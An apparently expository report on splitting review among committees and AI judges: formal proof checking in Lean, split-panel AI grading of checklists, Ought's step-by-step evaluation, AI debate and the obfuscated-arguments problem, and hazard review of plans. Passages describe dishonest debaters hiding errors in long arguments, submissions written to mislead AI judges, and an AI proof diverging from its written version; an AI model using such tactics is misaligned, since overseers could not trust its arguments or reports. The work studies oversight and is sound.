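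A Lean expert can usually compare two short statements easily, but some formal statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, is an extreme example. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the AI company Axiom, describes the original proof as about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a formal version of about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. A person would have to read around 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure what the theorem states. In November, the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully.

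The same author thinks the strongest evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably leave a gap in the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. This argument works for theorems that a small mistake would easily make false, but it doesn't rule out a definition that makes a theorem too easy to prove.

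Checking definitions is a good job to divide. Each specialist could take the groups they know best and compare a few hundred lines with the standard textbooks. If one finds a wrong definition, the others can see the mismatch themselves. Every definition still has to be right, since any wrong one can change the theorem, but a small committee can check 5,600 lines, which it couldn't do with 43 million.

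Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A successful check in Lean does not show that the accompanying written proof is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) makes this point about OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, showing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that has to produce a proof Lean accepts can depart from the text, for example by replacing a faulty step with a different argument. The theorem is still proved, but a reader who wants to learn from the written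 argument or reuse one of its lemmas still needs someone to review it.

### The committee on Yang–Mills theory

A committee of five experts had to make these judgments in autumn 2026, when OpenAI brought it a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Besides the Lean proof, there was a written one of 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*).

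The committee started with the Lean proof. Its members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. At the start of November, they were therefore comparing the definitions and the problem statement with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and checking that the formal version agreed with the informal one.

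They found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. A theorem might show, for instance, that some quantum theory satisfies a list of general requirements that other theories also satisfy. Further checking by Lean would not have revealed this problem, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid.

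The committee responded by writing stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them. Such tests make disagreements about definitions easier to settle. Two physicists may at first disagree about whether a page of formal definitions captures Yang–Mills theory, but they can agree on properties that the theory must have, and a computer can then check a proof that the constructed theory has them. Choosing those properties takes deep knowledge of the subject. Weaker reviewers could help compare individual definitions with textbooks, but they might not know which property was missing.

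Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean cannot check this, and a reviewer can notice a missing credit only by knowing the earlier work. Several reviewers who each know a different part of the literature would therefore probably find more missing credits than one expert, and they could prove each one by pointing to the earlier paper.

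## Long checklists and long arguments: splitting one judgment into parts

A checklist is already divided into parts, whereas a committee reviewing a proof has to decide where to divide it. A law firm may list twenty things a contract summary must cover, and someone grading an attempt to reproduce a scientific result may have more than a hundred requirements to check. A reviewer can judge each item without knowing the verdicts on the others. But in an argument, a later step may rely on an earlier one, and a single false step can leave the conclusion unsupported.

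### Four ways to mark a checklist

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, tested whether AI judges mark a long checklist more accurately when they share it out. They describe four arrangements:

- One judge reads the work and gives a verdict on every item.
- One judge does the same with a larger budget, meant to match the whole panel's. The budget limits how much a judge may write or how often it may use its tools.
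- In a pooled panel, every judge gives a verdict on every item, and software combines the verdicts.
- In a split panel, each judge gives verdicts on a different group of items.

Every judge gets the complete work, even a judge that marks only one item. The split panel and the full-budget judge are meant to have the same budget per item, so comparing them should show the effect of a shorter list. Akinwande and colleagues report no scores for the pooled panel.

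Their main test used PaperBench, a collection of AI attempts to reproduce published AI research, which experts had marked requirement by requirement. One submission had 116 requirements. The table shows how well each arrangement agreed with the experts, measured by kappa, when each judge in the split panel had a single requirement:

| Claude model | One judge | One judge, full budget | Split panel |
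|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 |

The split panel of Sonnet judges did better than a single judge using the stronger Opus 4.6 (0.75 against 0.68) and tied with a single Opus judge given the full budget. However, the split panel of Haiku judges still did much worse than a single Sonnet judge. Opus also gained from splitting, so a team that can afford a panel of Opus judges would still get the best results that way.

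The judges in each panel were copies of one model and presumably shared many errors, so the improvement came from dividing the list, not from differences among the judges. In another test with Sonnet, splitting the list into groups of four raised kappa by 0.18 over a single judge. Taking a majority vote among several judges on each group added only about 0.01.

Despite its name, the full-budget judge had a smaller total budget than the split panel. With 116 items, it could write at most 8,000 tokens (fragments of words), while each of the 116 split judges could write 1,500. This probably explains little of the gap, because Akinwande and colleagues found that a higher limit alone changed kappa by at most 0.04. But the split panel also read the submission 116 times, while the full-budget judge read it once.

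On a second submission, with 174 requirements, the split Sonnet panel again beat the single judge, but its kappa was only 0.165, compared with the single judge's 0.046. Both are close to chance, so a team couldn't have relied on either. Splitting lets a judge give each item more attention, but it doesn't help if the judge lacks the ability to assess the item.

### Legal and clinical checklists

The gains were smaller on legal work, which lawyers had marked against professional checklists. The test covered 13 tasks, and the judges also received the source contract, typically about 34,000 tokens long. A single Opus 4.8 judge's kappa fell from 0.672 with four items to 0.538 with twenty. On the complete checklists, judges with four items each reached 0.655, compared with 0.612 for one judge and 0.628 for one judge with the full budget. For Sonnet and Haiku, the advantage over the full-budget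 judge could be due to chance. Splitting the checklist among Sonnet judges gave 0.622, about the same as a single Opus 4.8 judge.

The clinical test used a standard list of 22 questions about possible bias in a medical trial, such as whether the researchers randomly assigned patients to treatments. Haiku's kappa rose from 0.340 to 0.416 when each judge had one question, while the full budget made no difference. This increase closed more than half of the gap to a single Sonnet judge, which scored 0.470. Sonnet gained nothing from splitting, and in one comparison, split Opus 4.8 judges scored about 0.05 lower than a full-budget judge.

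Twenty-two questions were apparently too many for the weakest model but not for the others. A team therefore can't tell from a checklist's length alone whether to split it, and needs to test its own judge on short and long lists with known answers.

### When one judge is enough

Splitting also didn't help when a judge could check each item easily. In one test, judges compared facts from short biographies with the subject's Wikipedia article. Even with thirty facts per judge, splitting changed kappa by less than 0.02.

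In another test, Opus 4.8 reviewed up to 64 separate code changes at once. Its score for telling faulty changes from sound ones rose from 0.75 with eight changes to 0.83 with 64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Splitting the 64 changes among four judges lowered the score to 0.76. Seeing many changes together may have helped the single judge rank them.

Sometimes a single judge does not need the work divided if it has a larger budget and an instruction to work step by step. When Haiku had to find the wrong answers in a list of 64 multiplications, one judge reached a kappa of 0.51 with the ordinary budget and 1.00 with the larger budget and the instruction. The split panel reached 0.97.

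A cheaper alternative to splitting is to have one judge write a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each item. On the legal checklists, Sonnet did as well with a table as with splitting (0.614 against 0.611). On the long research checklist, Opus 4.8 with a table was only 0.019 behind the split panel when there were 16 requirements, but 0.173 behind when there were all 116. With all 116, the table also did worse than a plain list of verdicts.

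Splitting also made judges harder to fool with submissions written to mislead them, though it did not protect them against every such attempt.

### How many items one judge can handle

Akinwande and colleagues explain their results with a simple account of a judge's capacity. Suppose a judge has *n* items to mark and a total budget of *b*. Its chance of catching a particular unmet requirement is

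*r* × *g*(*b*/*n*) × *h*(*n*).

Here *r* is the chance that the evidence can expose the failure. *g* rises with the budget per item, and *h* falls once the list is longer than the judge can handle. Stronger judges can handle longer lists. A larger budget for one judge raises only *g*. Splitting the list among judges who each have the original budget raises *g* by the same amount and also raises *h*, because each judge has a shorter list.

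In another multiplication test, Haiku's kappa was 0.49 when it had 1,024 tokens to check 32 multiplications, and 0.72 when it had 256 tokens to check 8. Four judges with 256 tokens each could therefore cover the same 32 multiplications with the same total budget.

The formula accounted for 91% of the variation in that test, but Akinwande and colleagues fitted it to only twelve combinations of list length and budget, using one weak model. The formula also can't explain why splitting sometimes did harm, because *h* never rises as a list gets longer.

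False alarms may be part of the reason, since the formula covers only missed failures. When Akinwande and colleagues had a Sonnet judge report which of its 174 requirements it had checked, it listed only 16% of them. It caught every unmet requirement, but it also rejected 74% of those that experts considered met.

Giving each judge a group of requirements can work better than giving each judge just one. On the submission with 116 requirements, Sonnet judges with 32 requirements each reached a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for judges with one requirement each and 0.70 for a single judge with the whole list. The groups of 32 also used about one twenty-third as much input as one requirement per judge, because fewer judges had to read the submission.

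This may be partly because judges overthink when they have very little to do. In the multiplication test, judges with only four items and plenty of budget raised more false alarms. Judges may also apply a more consistent standard when they see related requirements together. The exact advantage of groups of 32 is uncertain because a single Sonnet judge's score on this submission varied from about 0.55 to 0.70 between experiments. On the clinical questions, however, Haiku did best with one question per judge.

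### Splitting a single item

Akinwande and colleagues also tried dividing individual requirements. One judge broke a requirement into two to four smaller checks, other judges answered these using the full submission, and a last judge reached a verdict from their answers without rereading the submission. Compared with plain splitting, this lowered agreement with the experts in seven of eleven combinations of model and dataset and raised it in three.

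The largest gain was 0.118, on the research submission, where some requirements broke down into parts that judges could verify. The largest loss was 0.174, on the clinical questions. Human assessors cited a single paragraph for only 13% of their answers to those questions and drew on the whole study for the rest, so a judge who combines short answers about such a study loses much of what the assessors used.

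The checklist's items were chosen so that each could have a separate verdict. If those items are split further, someone has to decide whether the parts together support the conclusion, as reviewers of an argument must.

### Judging one step of an argument

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, the research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

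Some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and its quotations. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely to be valid, so a true claim would be rejected if even one step seemed unlikely to be valid.

Ought analysed 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim gave a median estimate of 50% that it was true. With the full argument split into about four steps, the judges' combined verdicts were right for 69% of claims. They accepted only 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. In a simpler version, judges saw the main claim with a few quotations and no subclaims, and their verdicts were right for 65%. The experiment was too small to show a difference between the two versions.

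These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining verdicts after seeing the data. Judges who saw no evidence also did slightly better than chance, at 55%, when Ought chose a rule for them the same way. Other rules for the four-step arguments gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%.

The best rule accepted an argument only if nearly every judge gave every step at least a 23% chance of being valid, which is close to rejecting an argument when any judge objects. A rule that used the judges' median estimate with a 75% threshold was right for only 55% of claims. The judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read, so a few very low estimates were more informative than the typical one.

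Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that they were older (one was a college graduate, for instance), but no short quotation could show this. A judge limited to a few hundred characters had no good reason to reject the claim.

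Judges also overlooked gaps between the subclaims and the conclusion. In one case, the subclaims were that a reviewer discussed a film's political statements and was excited that the film was spreading despite a ban in China. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement was reaching the world. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic view of history was spreading. The second expert couldn't explain this, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review.

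Ought did not have a group of ordinary judges read the complete reviews, so the experiment can't measure how much accuracy was lost by splitting them. The reviews were only about a page long, and Ought used the experts' own readings as the correct answers. For texts this short, one careful reader of the whole page would probably do better than the committee. Ought hoped the method would eventually work for collections of books that no one person could read.

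### Passing unfinished work along

Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a related experiment called relay programming. People took turns working on mathematical programming puzzles for about ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Each person could read the original puzzle and the notes so far, but nobody saw the whole process.

One participant recalled making the most progress when the notes gave a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On some puzzles, the notes had grown to ten pages, and reading them took the full ten minutes. This is only one person's account, and the participants were solving puzzles rather than reviewing finished work. But a review committee loses time in the same way if each member has to understand what the others have done before starting.

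### What each reviewer could see

The checklist judges and Ought's judges both had narrow questions, but the checklist judges saw all the evidence and Ought's judges saw only a fragment of it. The studies differed in many other ways, including their use of AI models and people, so they don't prove that access to the evidence caused the difference in results. Access is still a likely cause, because in the individual mistakes Ought analyzed, the missing context would have exposed several false claims.

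A reviewer doesn't always need to read the whole work. Modular proof checking, for example, can work because a mathematical condition such as "*p* is odd" takes only a few words to pass on. The tone of a film review or the overall quality of a clinical trial is much harder to summarise, so a reviewer usually has to read the original.

Giving every reviewer the complete evidence takes much less time with AI judges than with people. If ten lawyers each read a long contract to mark two items, they spend most of their time reading the same pages. A human committee would save little labour this way, so its best choice may be two or three reviewers with longer lists, or one reviewer who takes breaks.

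### Errors that nobody can find

Reviewers who can see a whole argument may still be unable to find its mistake. Barnes and Christiano described this difficulty in *Debate update* in 2020, after organising debates between people about physics questions. They used Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate format, so one debater in each pair had to defend a wrong answer. To keep the judge's task manageable, the debaters broke their arguments into smaller claims and then argued about only one of them.

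Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew which step contained the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater could only say that there was a mistake somewhere and that each particular step was probably fine.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but no publicly known method can find them in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these statements is false. If the honest debater always knew which one to challenge, the debaters could keep dividing the range until they reached a factor, and the honest debater would have a practical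 way to factor the number.

In this example, a judge might notice that the test for primes is much easier to check than a search for factors. Barnes and Christiano therefore don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. They were more worried about the physics debates, because they constructed such arguments for every question they had been studying, and these arguments looked much like honest ones.

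A debater can construct these arguments by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the conclusion is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater uses the subclaim to support the conclusion, then defends it with further subclaims of the same kind. Each subclaim sounds like something an honest person would say, and the debater doesn't need to know which ones are false.

The judge can't reject every long argument that a single mistake would ruin, because honest arguments can have the same form. Two honest physics arguments each had about 30 parts when less than half of the argument had been written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% sure about a part to side with the honest debater. If each of 30 parts independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 30 are right is 74%.

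A committee large enough to check every step would find the mistake, as long as its members could recognise it. When the argument is too large for that, reviewers who check a random sample will usually see only sound steps, whether the argument is honest or not, like the referees who examined part of Hales's proof. Barnes and Christiano concluded that random checks can establish an argument only if it is small or if many of its steps would have to be wrong for it to fail.

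AI systems make long arguments more likely. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI model's reasoning may be short even when a version people could check is too long for the model to write out. Reviewers would then have to examine a small part of an argument that nobody has written in full.

### Estimating the chance of an error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the mistake. One AI model, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and labels its estimate too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question simple enough for a person to answer. The prover earns points for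 identifying errors in the estimates, with more points for larger errors.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and still conclude that the whole argument fails. To win many points, the prover would have to pick the false subclaim, which it can't do reliably. A random choice will probably land on a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the mistake again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point.

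Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover in this way without needing vastly more computing power. They have since corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version of their paper. The estimator's work grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so the prover has to split its argument into only a few parts at a time.

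An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. The estimator can defeat an unstable argument, even a correct one, by casting slight doubt on every part.

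Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it safer to reject some correct arguments than to accept false ones. For a large code change, they suggest that the prover provide many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one.

### Arguments that are cheap to check

The value of ρ depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that most of 99 published papers support a claim because 66 of them do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misreported, so ρ is about 4. A reviewer who checks ten of the 66 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one of these. But if only 50 of the 99 papers supposedly support the claim, one bad paper would overturn the majority, so ρ is 50, and ten random checks have only a 20% chance of finding that paper. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold, ρ is 1,000.

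*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) bases a simpler debate on this calculation. The critic first checks whether the argument is too sensitive to errors in its parts, and wins immediately if it is. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The critic needs to understand the argument's structure, but doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

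If the conclusion is false, each round has at least a 1 in ρ chance of moving to a false subclaim. After *d* rounds, the chance of reaching a mistake a person can see is at least 1 in ρ^*d*. Suppose each of the 99 papers also rests on 99 pieces of evidence, with ρ equal to 4 at both levels. A single pass then has at least a 1 in 16 chance of exposing a false conclusion, and 47 passes have a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean examining 9,801 pieces of evidence.

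Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that only asks people for verdicts on individual questions can do much better. Adding reviewers therefore doesn't reduce the total work of checking a fragile argument, although they can share it. To reduce that work, the argument's author has to supply further evidence that would support the conclusion even if some of the original evidence turned out to be wrong.

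These results are mathematical, and neither paper tests its method on real debates. They assume that people judge the final small questions correctly, but Ought's judges often disagreed about single steps. They also assume that someone can divide the argument so that correct answers to the parts give a correct answer to the whole. For example, if the 99 papers were about the wrong question, checking a sample of ten wouldn't reveal it.

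## Plan safety: hazards that lie between the parts

A flawed proof contains a false step that a reviewer can find, but a plan can be dangerous even when every step is correct, because two steps that are harmless separately may do damage together. A plan is therefore safe only if every step is safe and so is every combination of steps that could affect each other.

One valid objection shows that a plan is unsafe, and the person who raises it can often demonstrate it, for instance by tracing a pipe on a drawing. Nobody can demonstrate safety this way, because plans have no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, and trial runs provide little evidence when accidents are rare. A procedure that causes an accident one time in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 trial runs without one. To be 95% sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 runs without an accident,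 but people carry out many plans only once. Committees are poorly suited to this task, since laboratory groups had less of an advantage when it was uncertain whether a solution would work.

### Ten correct verdicts on an unsafe plan

Suppose a hospital plans to replace its main electrical switchboard in ten steps. In step 4, staff move the intensive care unit onto the backup generator. In step 7, they test the fire alarm, which automatically closes a valve on the generator's fuel line. The reviewer of step 4 correctly confirms that the generator is powerful enough for the unit, and the reviewer of step 7 correctly confirms that the test follows normal procedure, but the unit still loses power.

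If ten reviewers each check one step of a plan and are each right 95% of the time, all ten are right only 60% of the time, and they have checked only the individual steps. The steps also form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, which no reviewer has examined. If each pair independently has a 1% chance of creating a hazard, a plan made of ten safe steps has a 36% chance of containing at least one. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of steps, reaching 4,950 for a plan with 100 steps.

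Checking every pair creates a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose reviewers judge each of the ten steps and 45 pairs separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate on each verdict. A completely safe plan would then draw 2.75 objections on average, and would draw none only 6% of the time.

Reviewers can shorten the list by recording what each step uses and changes, then comparing only the steps that involve the same thing. The modules in Barkallah and colleagues' proof checker, which state their premises and conclusions, serve a similar purpose. But this is harder with plans, because whoever wrote step 7 may not know that the alarm closes a fuel valve. The record for that step would then mention only the alarm, and reviewers would have no reason to compare it with the generator.

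### Dividing by step or by type of hazard

Reviewers can instead each read all ten steps and look for one type of hazard, such as fire, loss of power or infection. The power reviewer then sees both step 4 and step 7, but may still miss the danger because the valve belongs to the fire-safety system. The fire reviewer knows about the valve but isn't thinking about intensive care.

It should help to define each reviewer's job by the harm to prevent rather than the equipment to inspect. A reviewer who must rule out a power failure in intensive care has to ask what could stop the generator, and the possible causes include the fire alarm.

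Whether it is better to divide a plan by step or by type of hazard depends on how many hazards come from interactions between steps. Suppose reviewers who each study a single step catch 90% of the hazards within steps but no interactions, while reviewers who each read the whole plan for one type of hazard catch 70% of the hazards within steps and 50% of the interactions. If a fifth of all hazards are interactions, dividing by step catches 72% of hazards and dividing by type catches 66%. If two fifths are interactions, the figures are 54% and 62%. The two methods catch the same share when interactions make up about 29% of hazards.

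These detection rates are invented, but a team could roughly estimate the share of hazards that come from interactions between steps by looking at its own past accidents. It should also consider reading time, since five hazard reviewers each read the whole plan, while ten step reviewers read it once between them. In the closest experiments, which used software documents, assigning each reviewer one class of fault helped greatly in the original study but not when other researchers repeated it.

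### Facts that only one member knows

If the reviewers met, they could connect steps 4 and 7, since one knows about the generator and another might know about the valve. Groups often fail to make such connections. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks on which each member's facts favour a worse option but the group's combined facts favour the best one. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, describe them as tasks on which groups could outperform individuals.

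For example, three reviewers must choose between plans A and B. All three know of the same two hazards in B, and each knows of one hazard in A that the others don't. Each therefore sees one hazard in A and two in B, and prefers A. Together they know of three hazards in A, so if all the hazards are equally serious, their unanimous vote for A is wrong.

Stasser and Titus reported the best-known experiment of this kind in 1985. In a simulated political caucus, each group member read descriptions of the candidates that left out some of the facts and made the best candidate look worse. The members could have put together all the facts by talking, but groups tended to choose the candidate that most members had preferred before the discussion.

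One reason is that a fact known to more people has more chances to be mentioned. If each person mentions any given fact they know with probability 0.5, a fact known to all three members of a group comes up 88% of the time, and a fact known to only one comes up 50% of the time. In a group of six, the figures are 98% and 50%. Adding members who know only the common facts makes the discussion more repetitive without making the unique fact any more likely to come up.

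The failure is common. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research and found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

People judge new facts in light of the option they already prefer. Later experiments suggest that, for this reason, almost half of all groups would fail even if they exchanged all the relevant information and coordinated perfectly.

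Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that these groups made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. An easier precaution is to collect written lists of hazards before any discussion, so that hazards known to only one person appear alongside those everyone knows.

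Hidden-profile experiments may exaggerate the problem for some safety reviews. The researchers distribute the facts so as to mislead participants, who have to weigh many minor points. In a safety review, a single fact can settle the matter once somebody mentions it. But participants at least know that their facts concern the choice in front of them. A reviewer who knows about the fuel valve may not realise that it matters until someone else brings up the generator.

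### Two hospital teams and their lists

Safety engineers have procedures for searching a process for hazards more systematically than an ordinary meeting does. One of the most common is failure mode and effects analysis, which the aerospace and car industries use widely and hospitals have used since the early 1990s. A team from several professions maps the process, then lists the ways each part could fail. It scores each failure, usually out of ten, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect, and multiplies the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

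*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined the work of two such teams, from different hospitals in the same English health trust. In 2009 the teams separately analysed how staff gave patients the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams described the same five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they would have told the trust to spend its money on different problems.

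This result is bad for a hospital that relies on one team, but it supports merging lists. The two teams together found 83 failures, two thirds more than either found alone. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. If each list were a random sample of all the failures, there would be about 147 in total (50 × 50 / 17), and the merged list would be missing about 64. The true number could be higher, because teams tend to notice the same obvious failures. It could also be lower, if the teams described some failures in different words or the two hospitals had different weaknesses.

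Merging the two teams' lists would still have left out omitted doses. Shebl and colleagues compared the lists with 22 incidents involving these drugs that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of failure behind 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the records. A third team of similar people might well have missed this type too, but anyone who read the records would have found it. The researchers concluded that teams need sources of information besides their members' own experience.

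A senior doctor from outside the teams who saw their work also pointed out that they had left out the failure to check for allergies and the failure to record a patient's weight and age. The researchers had asked 56 staff for comments and only three replied, so other readers might have found more gaps.

The records are an imperfect standard because they contain only the incidents that staff noticed and reported. The sample is also small, as only 14 of the 70 people invited took part in the teams.

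The way a team works may matter as much as its size. One study summarized in *Sample records for effect analysis fmea* used interviews and questionnaires with 24 members of two other teams. Members of one team rated how well their team had worked much higher than members of the other team rated theirs. The researchers attributed the difference to leadership, objectives and whether the people responsible for the process attended. This evidence comes from members' opinions rather than counts of the hazards each team found. But attendance plausibly matters for finding hazards, because the person who runs a process may be the only one who knows about something like the fuel valve.

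Shebl and colleagues did not have an expert analyse the same process alone, so their results can't show whether either team did better than a specialist would have. The results do suggest that a specialist working alone should not be confident of having a complete list.

### When to average and when to allow a veto

After a committee has listed the hazards, it still has to decide whether the plan can go ahead. Averaging the members' estimates works well if they all know about a hazard and disagree only about how likely it is, because their errors partly cancel.

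Averaging works badly when one reviewer knows about a hazard that the others have missed. Suppose four reviewers put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, while a fifth, who knows about the fuel valve, puts it at 60%. The average is 13.6%, so the plan passes if the limit is 20%. With nine uninformed reviewers instead of four, the average falls to 7.8%, even though the extra estimates add no information about the valve.

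Multiplying scores, as hospital teams do, can hide a serious hazard in a similar way. Shebl and colleagues give the example of two failures that both score 8 for detection. One has a severity of 3 and a probability of 8, and the other has a severity of 8 and a probability of 3. Both totals are 192, so a frequent nuisance and a rare injury rank as equally urgent.

The ranking is also sensitive to small disagreements. If one reviewer rates severity a point higher, the mild failure's score jumps to 256, while the severe failure's rises only to 216. The ratings only show order, so a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 4, and multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning.

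Letting any reviewer veto the plan avoids both problems, but the committee will also stop many safe plans. Suppose 5 plans in 100 contain a serious hazard. Five independent reviewers each notice it 30% of the time, and each objects to 5% of safe plans:

| Objections needed to stop a plan | Dangerous plans stopped (out of 5) | Safe plans stopped (out of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.2 | 21.5 |
| Two | 2.4 | 2.1 |

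Compared with requiring two objections, the single veto stops 1.8 more dangerous plans and about 19 more safe ones. The single veto is worth having if an accident costs more than about 11 needless stops. If each stop delays a project by a month and costs $50,000, an accident has to cost more than about $540,000 to justify the veto. Many accidents in an intensive care unit would cost far more than that, but a mistake in an office move probably wouldn't.

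The veto becomes much cheaper if it only pauses the plan until an engineer has checked the objection. If the check costs $200, the accident has to cost only about $2,000 for the single veto to be worthwhile. Reviewers have to name a specific hazard, since an engineer can check whether an alarm closes a valve but not whether a plan "feels risky". The check also has to be right, because dismissing a real hazard after a quick look loses the benefit of the veto.

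Reviewers may also behave differently when they hold a veto. Those who expect blame for accidents but not for delays will probably object more often, and those who fear their manager's reaction may keep quiet. The rates in the table could therefore shift once a committee adopts the rule.

### AI judges and responses to danger

AI agents increasingly make plans and carry them out, so developers want AI models to judge whether those plans are safe. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, includes a check on its AI judges. Two experts separately graded 400 responses and settled their disagreements. They checked whether each response identified the source of the risk and chose a suitable next action and, where applicable, whether it asked the right question or set the right safety limits.

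GPT-5 agreed with the experts more closely than any other AI judge. In the smaller of the test's two parts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had a false-positive rate of 5.9%, which corresponds to passing 3 of the 51 responses the experts failed.

This is encouraging, but grading a response to a risk is easier than finding the hazards in a long plan. The sample also included only responses whose general type matched the reference answer. The study compared single judges with the experts, so it does not show whether a panel would have caught the remaining errors.

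None of the studies of hidden profiles, hospital teams or AI judges described here compared a committee of weaker reviewers with a single expert at judging whether a plan was safe. A fair test would use plans with known hazards, some within steps and some between them. It would give the expert and the committee the same total time, and count both the hazards each found and the needless objections each raised.

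### Choosing between safety research proposals

Some related evidence comes from research proposals, which are also plans that reviewers judge before anyone carries them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

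The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the proposal that researcher preferred an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and no other model's result was clearly different from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

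With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. The researchers also scored the quality of each proposal, not whether it would be dangerous to carry out, so a model could do badly on this test and still be good at spotting hazards.

The comparison also favoured the people because they could discuss the proposals and the models could not. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. A reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the results may not reflect either side's best judgment.

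A panel of models would probably not close the gap. If thirteen judges were each right 60% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right 77% of the time, matching the people. But AI judges share many errors, and only one of the models tested, Fable 5, reached 60%. It improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort to 60% at its highest.

### What discussion changed

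The researchers' own scores show how hard it is to pool judgments of this kind. Baig and colleagues measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
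| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

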